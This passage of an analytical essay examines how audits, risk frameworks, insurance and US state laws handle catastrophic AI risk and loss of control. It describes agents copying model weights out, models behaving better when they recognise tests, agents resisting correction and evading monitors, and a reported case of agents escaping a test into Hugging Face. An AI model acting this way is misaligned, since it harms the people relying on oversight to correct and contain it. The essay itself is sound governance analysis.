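The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that a special scheme is necessary. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already paid some claims and a specialist market would develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But this overlooks moral hazard. Even if no disaster followed, a government guarantee could encourage developers to take more risks because somebody else would bear the loss. Trout and colleagues warn that the US terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy and has encouraged risk-taking in this way. An industry fund would reduce the problem by giving developers a reason to watch one another, but their liability would still stop at the fund's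 limit.

Another objection is that insurance may not make companies safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance and concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS accepts much of this history but argues that AI insurers need better data and independent checks from the start. Fathom, a non-profit that advocates having licensed organisations carry out such checks, funded the CSIS paper.

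Insurance could help with the worst cases only by preventing them. Trout and colleagues concede that no institution can insure against human extinction, but argue that covering related, smaller disasters may help to control the risk. That depends on insurers inspecting and restricting dangerous systems before a loss. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers had done this kind of preventive work badly.

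## Attempts to write catastrophic AI risk into audits and risk management

Most of the guidance and insurance policies that ordinary companies use rarely mention loss of control. Since 2025, several groups have started with catastrophic risk instead and looked for ways to audit it. They include a security association, the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, researchers who study frontier developers, and the Illinois legislature. Each needs something an auditor can check and someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

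### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Cloud Security Alliance announced its Catastrophic Risk Annex on 29 April 2026. It runs the project through the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit it launched to work on AI security and safety. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety work, is funding the project. The project's web page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, gives the aim as "Turning existential AI concern into auditable controls", which describes what Callon called translation more openly than any other profession has.

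The Annex will extend the AI Controls Matrix, which had grown to 247 control objectives by June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Alliance plans to identify the existing controls that matter most for catastrophic risk, write new ones to fill gaps, and specify what evidence an independent assessor should see. The scenarios include "loss of human oversight" and "uncontrolled system behavior", according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

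Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) gives this timetable:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | A catalogue of high-risk scenarios; controls on autonomy, tools and containment; evidence requirements such as logs and incident drills |
| October to December 2026 | Test methods for tool restrictions, rollback, containment and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) |
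| January to June 2027 | Pilot assessments at AI labs, other companies and cloud providers; training for assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Public registry entries and a report on the state of catastrophic risk controls |

In August, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) publicized the project again, this time with three phases: writing the controls, convening experts to test them, and running pilot audits. According to the project page, the expert group, drawn from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security, is already at work. The page names two co-leads, both Alliance executives, but no other members, and it contains no draft controls. It also shows the writing continuing into 2027, so the April timetable may have slipped.

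According to the April announcement, assessors might verify, for example, that nobody can bypass human approval, that kill switches and rollback work "under pressure", and that monitoring can detect unexpected behaviour. Testing kill switches would fill a gap in COSO's profile for autonomous agents. Most of these tests address a model's opportunity to do harm, as OWASP's remedies do. Monitoring for unexpected behaviour comes closest to covering the model's own tendencies.

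No test can prove that a safeguard "cannot be bypassed". If a safeguard survives *n* independent attempts, an assessor can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts, and the result would apply only to attempts like those in the test. The Alliance describes its subject as the "highest-impact, lowest-probability risks", which are the hardest to check this way.

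The Alliance also plans to concentrate on what assessors can test in production. This is sensible for an audit programme, but it could have the same effect as NIST's evidence rule. A hidden goal that nobody knows how to test for might appear in the catalogue of scenarios with no control attached.

### What the EU Code requires

CSET explains that the European Code already requires companies that follow it to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can leave out loss of control. But the Code applies to far fewer companies. Its chairs drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

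The company has to go through these steps:

1. Identify. The company lists the large-scale risks its model could pose. Loss of control is always on the list. The company then writes scenarios for each risk.
2. Analyse. It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. Some tests must be open-ended, to find behaviour nobody expected.
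3. Set acceptance criteria. It defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for errors, such as tests that understate a model's abilities or safeguards that somebody, or the model, gets around.
4. Mitigate. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, or restricting or withdrawing the model. It has to assess the risks again before it proceeds.
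5. Report. It sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes what would make the justification fail. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test.

After release, the company normally has to update the report every six months if the model is among its most capable. It also has to report serious incidents, within five days if a model copies its own weights out of the company. The Code therefore provides for a security breach with no human intruder, which many cyber insurance policies do not.

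The Code lets companies express their risk estimates as a matrix, and one of its examples combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Cox's criticism of matrices applies here too. But for loss of control, companies must also use tiers based on capabilities, so they can't dismiss the risk just by rating it unlikely.

However, the company chooses the tiers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must decide in advance what risk they will accept, which makes it harder to move the limit after a bad test result. Companies can still set a lenient limit at the start. METR (2025), which tests frontier models, has published a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. The template saves work, but a company could copy the wording without doing the analysis.

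### Internal audit inside frontier developers

The Code also draws on auditing practice. It calls for companies to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk processes are adequate. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what this would involve. They found that frontier developers already pay for outside tests of their models and for security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone independently checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

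They divide the work into three layers:

| Layer | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, refusals and filters | Fast | High |
| System | Access, logging, monitoring, incident response and protection of model weights | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and the power to override them | Slowly | Low |

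Gomez and colleagues warn against auditing only governance. A developer with a small budget would be tempted to do this, because governance is the cheapest layer to audit and its findings last longest. Their example is Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident procedures but suffered a large data breach in 2017, when attackers used known weaknesses it had not fixed. Michael Power's theory would predict that kind of failure.

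Timing is another difficulty. Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that developers release major models about every 110 days and that training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, a developer could release three models between annual audits and be using four times as much training compute by the second. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent audits after serious incidents, and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, which is still about half the time between major releases.

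Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. A team of employees alone could see the most sensitive material, but outsiders might accuse it of "marking one's own homework". An outside firm would look more independent but would need access to secrets that a developer may not want to share. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the evidence directly. Financial auditors also accept managers' statements, but treat them as weak evidence unless something else supports them.

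Even a well-designed internal audit is limited by its mandate, because the board approves the audit plan and the auditors report to the board. If the directors have knowingly accepted a high risk to the public, their auditors can confirm that the company is managing it as agreed.

### From a risk tolerance to a testable control

Older industries begin by deciding how much risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable.

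In a framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, a developer starts from a similar figure and works out what to measure. Risk indicators measure how dangerous a model is, and control indicators measure how well its safeguards work. The framework adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation. Murray and colleagues developed a way to do the calculations, which Ziosi and colleagues summarise as choosing a scenario, splitting it into events, estimating each event with the help of test results, and combining the estimates.

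In a hypothetical example, a developer lets AI agents work on the servers that hold its model weights. It will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an agent copies the weights out and causes more than $1 billion in damage.

1. The agents carry out 1 million tasks a year on these servers.
2. Tests suggest that an agent tries to copy the weights in 1 task out of 100,000, or 10 times a year. This rate is the risk indicator.
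3. The developer guesses that 1% of successful copies would cause damage of that size. It can therefore tolerate 0.01 successful copies a year.
4. The safeguards can let through no more than 1 attempt in 1,000, because 0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.001.
5. The monitoring system misses 5% of attempts. The network barrier behind it can therefore fail in no more than 2% of those cases, because 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02. These two failure rates are the control indicators.

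The requirement changes when a new model behaves differently:

| Attempts per task | Attempts a year | Highest tolerable failure rate for the barrier | Clean tests needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 20% | About 15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2% | About 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

An auditor could use this table. If a new model tried to copy the weights ten times as often, the developer would have to make its safeguards ten times better or take the agents off those servers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a similar arrangement, with tiers based on expected harm, each requiring its own safeguards.

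The calculation shows the developer's assumptions, but they may be wrong. The 1% in step 3 is a guess, and if the true figure is 10%, the safeguards need to be ten times as good. A model that recognises tests may make fewer attempts during tests than in deployment. The two safeguards may also fail together. If every agent able to fool the monitor could also get through the barrier, the yearly risk would be 0.5%, which is 50 times the developer's limit.

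The method also suits misuse better than loss of control. Murray and colleagues compare each scenario with a baseline in which people have no AI, and no such baseline exists for an AI system escaping its developer's control. Researchers have used the approach to model nine cybersecurity risks, where the baseline can draw on attacks from long before criminals had AI.

### What remains unsolved

Ziosi and 28 co-authors went through each stage of risk management and listed the problems that frontier AI creates, without proposing solutions. Several would affect the invented developer:

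- Most developers have no risk tolerance of this kind. They use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. These show that harm is possible, but not how likely it is in a particular setting.
- Many safeguards are new, so there is very little evidence of how well they work in normal use.
- Developers often assess only the risk a model adds compared with an earlier or rival model. If each of five releases adds 10%, each step looks small, but the total risk rises by 61%.
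- Nobody has agreed how to combine several risks, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.
- Developers often use their most advanced models internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.
- Outside assessors who see only a model's answers may miss dangers, but deeper access makes theft or leaks more likely.

Problems in frontier AI risk management can be sorted by cause. Some arise because experts disagree, some because frontier AI doesn't fit established risk management, and some because companies have failed to put agreed practice into effect. Audits could help with the third kind, such as when developers apply their acceptance criteria inconsistently. They are less suitable where experts disagree, because a clean report could make an unsettled question look settled.

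Ziosi and colleagues list the effectiveness of safeguards among the problems on which experts lack consensus. The Annex depends heavily on solving that problem. Its pilot audits could provide some of the missing evidence if the Alliance publishes failures as well as successes.

### The state laws

Three US states have passed laws on how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging national standard for transparency. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

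| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes, stronger than California's |

The California and New York laws create demand for auditors only indirectly, since a developer that publishes claims about its safety work has a reason to have them checked. Illinois creates demand directly, but the market is small because its audit rule covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that the Illinois law may mark a new phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose.

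An engrossed version of an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also includes loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. One of the three kinds of incident that count is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

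The bill also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. NIST had removed deceptive behaviour from its definitions in 2024, two years before the Illinois legislature included it in this reporting duty.

The audit rules resemble those for company accounts. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety and must see unredacted documents. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

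An AI developer may restrict an auditor's copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. Auditors normally keep detailed working papers so that a reviewer can check their conclusions. An auditor who had to leave without notes might reach the right conclusion but find it hard to defend later.

### What an auditor would test

Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", as Latham & Watkins put it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance. The audit's main criteria are therefore the law's requirements and the developer's own safety framework.

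Suppose a framework promises stronger monitoring once a model can complete half of a set of sabotage tasks. The auditor could check:

- whether the framework covers models that evade control, including during internal use;
- whether the test records match the score the developer reported;
- whether the stronger monitoring was running when the developer released the model;
- whether the people who approved the release had the authority to do so.

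The law lets developers set their own thresholds, so the auditor could not fail the developer merely because half was too high. As with ISO/IEC 42001, this gives developers a reason to promise less. But a developer could hardly ignore loss of control, because the law lists it among the risks that a framework must cover. The developer's best excuse would be that the risk was not "foreseeable and material", but the published experiments and incidents make that harder to argue.

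The bill also requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". For company accounts, this phrase refers to an established set of rules, but frontier safety has no equivalent. The Annex could help to fill the gap. The Alliance plans to finish it in December 2027, a month before the Illinois audits begin. Developers must also describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and the Annex could enter the audits as one of these. An auditor who used the Annex might test a kill switch instead of only reading the policy on when to use one.

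The schemes differ in who carries out the check, but in those with published criteria, the company or its board decides how much risk is acceptable:

| Scheme | Criteria | Who sets the acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The Code and the company's framework | The company, which justifies its choice to the AI Office |
| Internal audit | An audit plan based on the company's risks | The company's board |
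| Illinois audit | The law and the company's framework | The company |
| Catastrophic Risk Annex | Controls still in preparation | Not yet announced |

### The safety-engineering objection

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems such as nuclear plants, objects to companies setting their own limits. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering and weakened it, which they call "safety revisionism". The paper is mainly about military AI, but the argument applies to any auditor who has to interpret a developer's claims.

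Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case, which in engineering is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The acceptable level of safety comes first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described a target for robustness "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the order, because the safety case helps to choose the target it should be used to check.

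They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to provoke harmful answers from a model, which does little to test whether the organisation could cope with a real attack.

Their most important criticism is that developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a failure rate. Engineers sort safety functions into four integrity levels by how often they fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. The network barrier in the invented example has a failure rate of 2%, so it would reach only the lowest level. An auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that it met the 0.01% limit.

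Khlaaf and Myers West also object to developers setting their own risk tolerances. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and society should decide which to accept. A developer that sets its own tolerance both measures the risks and decides which are acceptable.

One objection to the older methods is that a frontier model has no single use or defined environment. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, so companies should assess AI for each use. This would work for a hospital system or a weapon, but it is less helpful for a model that escapes from its developer's servers before anyone has put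 it to a particular use.

Another reply questions whether safety engineers alone should define "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) discusses a simpler definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argues that this conflicts with treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Within safety engineering, Habli and McDermid (2024) ask whether the field can realistically expand to cover the moral, social and economic harms of AI. These arguments justify a broader meaning of "safety", but not using a technical term such as "safety case" for something less demanding.

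Khlaaf and Myers West are least convincing when they dismiss concerns about autonomous AI as speculative. Their paper came out in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. Their definition of safety covers such cases, because it includes harm from "the system intent itself". An engineer could therefore treat a misaligned model like any other hazard, by setting a tolerable failure rate and choosing safeguards to meet it.

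Someone other than the developer would still have to set that rate. The Illinois legislature has defined how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, but it has not decided what likelihood of one is acceptable.

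## What was lost, distorted and kept

NIST removed misalignment from its list of AI risks, COSO's guidance never covered it, and OWASP and EY kept versions of it. Two projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that misalignment is common in published lists of AI risks but rare in US government documents.

### Counts from risk lists

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks from published frameworks. Its first version, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), sorted 777 risks from 43 documents into 23 categories. The category that covers misalignment, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", appeared in 46% of the documents, compared with 61% for privacy and 63% for unfair discrimination.

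In December 2025, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories. A revised paper, published in *Patterns* in 2026, covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks. The share of documents that mention misalignment rose slightly to 49%, partly because five of the new documents include it. The share for privacy fell to 56%, and the share for unfair discrimination stayed at 63%.

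A typical document covers only eight of the 24 categories in the current version, so the average category appears in about a third of documents. People who write general lists of AI risks have not neglected misalignment, which is the sixth most common category.

Slattery and colleagues started from a 2022 taxonomy that sorted language-model risks into six areas. They found that AI safety failures were among the most common risks that did not fit, so they added a seventh area for these failures. MIRI had similarly proposed that NIST add a separate misalignment category.

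The repository does not separate professional guidance from other work. It leaves out documents that cover only one sector or describe how to assess risks, so a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would not qualify. When it contained 65 documents, 35 had a corresponding author at a university. Only a few came from organisations closer to the professions. Among these, NIST's profile, a list from the technology company IBM and a 2018 report from the insurer Allianz all lack the misalignment category, but a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, includes it.

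The coding is also approximate. One reviewer coded each risk and put it in the single most relevant category. This may explain why the repository shows NIST's profile as omitting security weaknesses in AI systems, although information security is one of its twelve risks.

### Counts from government documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also maps AI governance documents with CSET. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the method in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, using more than 950 laws, standards and similar texts from CSET's AGORA archive. A 2026 CSET publication with the same title describes the expanded version of April 2026, which covers more than 1,000 documents.

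The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how fully each document covered each risk. The researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers, according to CSET, but the comparison used only six documents. The risks that most documents covered were security weaknesses, governance failure, unreliable AI, privacy and lack of transparency.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misinterpreted "governance failure", which made that result unusable. The Initiative also acknowledges that the model tended to count documents as covering a risk when they only contained language about governance. The results are further limited because most of the documents are US federal, many are only proposals, and professional guidance is again not a separate group.

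*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same ratings to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table compares its counts with the current version of the repository. "Detailed" means a document describes specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Risk lists that mention it | Federal documents that mention it | Of those, detailed |
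|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 38 (6%) | 26% |
| Privacy | 56% | 184 (27%) | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 87 (13%) | 43% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 34% | 332 (49%) | 22% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 7% | 9 (1%) | 11% |

Many federal documents have no reason to mention misalignment, such as a section of a law on flood monitoring that suggests AI as a possible research topic. Comparing misalignment with privacy partly corrects for this. Risk lists mention misalignment 88% as often as privacy, but federal documents mention it only 21% as often. Some of the federal documents also predate the warnings of 2023.

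Neither dataset has a category for loss of control, but two categories overlap with it. Of the federal documents, 123 mention dangerous capabilities and 64 mention loss of human agency. Between 123 and 225 documents, or 18% to 33% of the total, mention at least one of the three. This range overstates concern about loss of control, because "dangerous capabilities" includes helping people to build weapons.

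Hung and colleagues suggest that risks with an established regulatory category, such as privacy and security, are more likely to receive practical detail. Their figures support this only in absolute numbers. In their count, 48 documents cover privacy in detail and 73 cover security, against 10 for misalignment. The misalignment count is lower mainly because fewer documents mention the risk at all. Those that mention it are about as likely to describe specific measures as those that mention privacy.

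The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that governance documents put little emphasis on frontier systems. A smaller comparison, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores 21 regulations, voluntary frameworks and other instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score is 0.64. AI companies' own policies cover frontier risks most strongly, but the companies can change or abandon them. The scores are one person's judgement, but they fit the contrast between Anthropic's prospectus and the guidance most companies use.

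### One scenario in seven schemes

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a task. The agent pursues it in a way nobody intended, gets around staff who try to correct it, and damages other organisations' systems. The table shows where this event would fit in each profession's scheme. If a scheme does not name an owner, the table gives the people most likely to carry out the instructions.

| Scheme | Category | Owner | Control | Evidence | What drops out |
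|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Mainly information security | Whoever is responsible for deactivation | Deactivation protocols | Deactivation criteria; tests of safety measures | The wrong goal and the resistance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Chosen by the company | Managers who accept the remaining risk | Chosen by the company | Risk and impact assessments; statement of applicability | Possibly the whole event |
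| COSO's guidance | Autonomous task execution | Workflow steward | Approval of changes; segregation of duties | Override rates; simulation results | The resistance, and any way to stop the agent |
| OWASP's lists | Excessive agency; rogue agents | Developers and security staff | Fewer tools and permissions; approval of high-impact actions | Activity logs | The scale of harm to outsiders |
| EY's categories in a risk register | Goal misalignment | Named risk owner | Limited access; alerts; staff who can shut the agent down | Likelihood and impact scores | Whether anyone could recover |
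| Insurers' generative AI exclusions | Loss arising out of generative AI | The company, which bears the loss | None | The claim and the policy wording | The cause, and whether anyone could stop the agent |
| EU Code (exception) | Loss of control | The model's developer | Safeguards tied to capability tiers; withdrawal | Report to the AI Office, with test samples | An outside limit on acceptable risk |

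The EU Code keeps the most, and the Illinois law also covers models that evade control. Neither would apply to a company that only uses another developer's model.

### The agent's resistance

NIST's draft covered the idea that a system might oppose its operators under deceptive behaviour. NIST's is the only one of these schemes known to have lost that idea, since COSO's guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 never covered it.

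EY and OWASP are exceptions, because both describe agents that hide their aims or actions. EY offers no safeguard designed for such an agent, but OWASP's limits on permissions would restrict one.

Slattery and colleagues recorded who or what causes each risk in the repository, and whether the harm is "intentional", meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal. In the misalignment category, 51% of entries describe intentional action by an AI system. In the category for security weaknesses, 69% describe intentional action by people and none describes intentional action by an AI system. A company that records a resistant agent as a security weakness is therefore using a category that most writers associate with human attackers, and its investigators may look for an intruder who does not exist.

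### Irreversible harm

Almost none of these classifications distinguish severe harm from irreversible harm. An ordinary risk register has a column for impact but none for whether the harm could be undone. Two risks could both score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, even if the company could repair one in three days from backups and could never repair the other. If the second were an agent that had copied itself to unknown outside computers, the company might not know what to shut down.

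The professions were only partly responsible for this problem. Only eight of the 65 documents in the repository's April 2025 version explicitly define risk. Six of the definitions combine the likelihood of an event with its consequences or severity, and none mentions whether people can undo the harm. One of the six comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, whose separate definition of loss of control does depend on how hard it is to recover.

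Even rules written for catastrophes can leave out how long the harm lasts. The Illinois bill defines a catastrophe by the number of people killed or injured or the value of property damaged, so a one-day disaster and a permanent one can both qualify.

A company can prepare for a severe but temporary loss by buying insurance or keeping cash in reserve, but neither helps if nobody can stop the system causing the harm. Risk managers could add a column for the time and money needed to regain control, using the "cost of control" from ISO/IEC TS 8200. They would have to enter "unknown" for many frontier systems, but directors would learn more from that than from another impact score of 5.

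### Harm to outsiders

COSO's guidance, company disclosures and liability insurance all tend to treat harm to outsiders as a cost to the company. Software for managing AI risk can do the same. *GAF-Guard* (2025), which presents a system of AI agents for managing the risks of language models, bases the case for AI governance on the "legal, financial and reputational" damage that organisations may suffer from misuse.

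Exceptions include ISO/IEC 42001, the draft European risk standard, the Illinois law and the EU Code, which all cover harm to the public, and NIST's list, which includes several such harms.

The difference mostly reflects whom each document serves. COSO helps an organisation meet its objectives, a prospectus informs investors, and an insurance policy protects the customer who buys it. The US government directed NIST to write its profile, and the European Commission requested the European standards, so both had a public purpose from the start. Michael Power's prediction that organisations recast public harm as a threat to themselves therefore fits internal control and disclosure better than it fits standards.

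Treating public harm as liability can also be useful. If courts make a company pay for the damage its AI agent causes, a manager who counts only the company's losses still has a reason to prevent that damage. The incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company owns, so liability can account for moderate harm to outsiders but understates catastrophic harm.

### Missing data

Risk managers who use a risk matrix can mistake missing data for proof of a low likelihood. Companies keep their risk registers private, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

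In published documents, missing data more often led to exclusion, as in NIST's evidence rule and the US bank regulators' guidance on models. Some insurers also excluded AI losses they could not price, which suggests they feared the losses might be large.

Excluding a risk can do more damage than giving it a low score. A risk with a score of 1 still has an owner and comes up at the next review. An excluded risk has no owner or scheduled review, so nobody will reconsider it unless somebody notices that it is missing. Insurance is different, because customers who read the policy at least know that they will have to bear the excluded loss.

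Several schemes avoid the problem, including OWASP's ranking of prompt injection, the OCC's criteria for classifying AI and the EU Code's capability tiers.

The MIT repository contains no data on likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues recommend using its categories as a checklist, which would help a company notice that misalignment was missing from its risk register. The company would still have to decide what likelihood to enter.

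### What the professions added

The warnings of 2023 did not specify what any particular employee should do. A risk register gives each risk an owner, COSO recommends a steward for each AI-driven workflow, and the OCC's approach puts managers who already have budgets in charge. These arrangements make it harder for people in an organisation to assume that somebody else is responsible.

The professions also turned parts of a general worry about frontier AI into testable safeguards, such as read-only access, two-person approval and procedures for revoking an agent's credentials.

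Incident records, such as the Agent Incident Registry, are another gain. Other researchers have built taxonomies from real cases. The MIT AI Risk Repository added one based on 499 reported incidents with generative AI, and another, from the research organisation MITRE, that uses 135 chatbot incidents and links the risks to safeguards. Such records give insurers and risk managers some of the history they lack, but they are much more useful for estimating how often AI systems give wrong answers or delete files than for estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe that has not happened.

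Practitioners have gone further than most researchers and governments in at least one area, the risks from several AI systems interacting. Only 7% of the documents in the repository and 1% of the federal documents mention these risks. OWASP's list for agents has two entries on them, and one of EY's three categories covers them. Both organisations advise people who are connecting agents to one another, so they have a practical reason to consider the problem early.

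Professional guidance may matter most in sectors that governments have covered thinly. Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with a survey of 272 experts. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents mention the sector. The count excludes general financial laws that also apply to AI, so the sector has more rules than this suggests, but banks and insurers still have to work out many of the details themselves.

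Shared catalogues could restore some of what individual schemes left out. *GAF-Guard* uses an open-source library that combines risk lists from NIST, IBM and MIT, among others, and links related entries and controls. A company that started from NIST's list could use the library to find misalignment risks in MIT's list, but it would still need to find a control that worked.

### Institutional reform and false comfort

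Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make an argument that supports this kind of work in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on capability. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

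If they are right, auditors, risk managers and insurers matter because they influence how quickly organisations give AI more authority. Naming owners, limiting access and reporting incidents would also help with many kinds of failure, including ones nobody predicted. A company could restrict an agent's access to its customers' servers without first settling the debate about superintelligence.

The argument is weaker for dangers that do not depend on wide adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. Institutions may also move too slowly. Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

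Critics can also reply that ordinary safeguards may give false comfort. An invented example shows how this could happen. A company has 200 incidents a year with its agents, and in one of them an agent resists correction. New safeguards prevent 90% of the ordinary incidents but only 10% of the cases of resistance. The total falls to about 21, and the directors are so encouraged that they triple the number of agents:

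| | Ordinary incidents a year | Cases of resistance a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguards | 199 | 1 | 200 |
| After the safeguards | 19.9 | 0.9 | 20.8 |
| After tripling the agents | 59.7 | 2.7 | 62.4 |

The total is still 69% lower than at the start, but cases of resistance have nearly tripled. The safeguards reduced both kinds of incident, and the harm came from how the directors responded to that improvement. The company could avoid the mistake by counting cases of resistance separately, but incident databases do not always make this possible. The Agent Incident Registry, for example, also classifies agents directed by criminals as "rogue agents".

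Organisations may also adopt the language of catastrophic risk without changing what they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people use another field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" but keep their own methods and priorities. Hung and colleagues raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which documents acknowledge a risk without turning it into enforceable terms. They add that brief wording does not prove this, because lawmakers may have wanted to leave room for change.

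COSO kept its old method, but its guidance does not claim to deal with catastrophic risk, so it is a poor example of rhetorical cover. OWASP changed its method more, by extending least privilege to least agency. The Catastrophic Risk Annex will face the criticism most directly, because its stated purpose is to turn existential concern into controls.

These examples also give mixed support to Callon's idea of translation. COSO, the OCC and the insurers largely defined the problem to suit their existing tools, but OWASP's work on new forms of enforcement and the EU Code's required loss-of-control scenario are evidence against the idea.

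The best test of a translated safeguard is whether it works without the agent's cooperation. A database that blocks deletions until a person approves them passes this test, as do a bank's own payment records and an off switch that the model cannot reach. These measures reduce the risk from both careless and resistant agents. An agent's confidence scores, its reports on its own work and its behaviour in a test it can recognise all depend on its cooperation. They are reasonable evidence about ordinary errors, but a company should not use them to show that it can control a system that resists.

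By this test, the case for translation is strongest for companies that use agents for limited tasks, because they can put many of their safeguards outside the agent's reach. It is weaker for frontier developers, because their models may be able to find weaknesses in the safeguards, and because developers increasingly use those models to write the code and do the safety research that the safeguards depend on.
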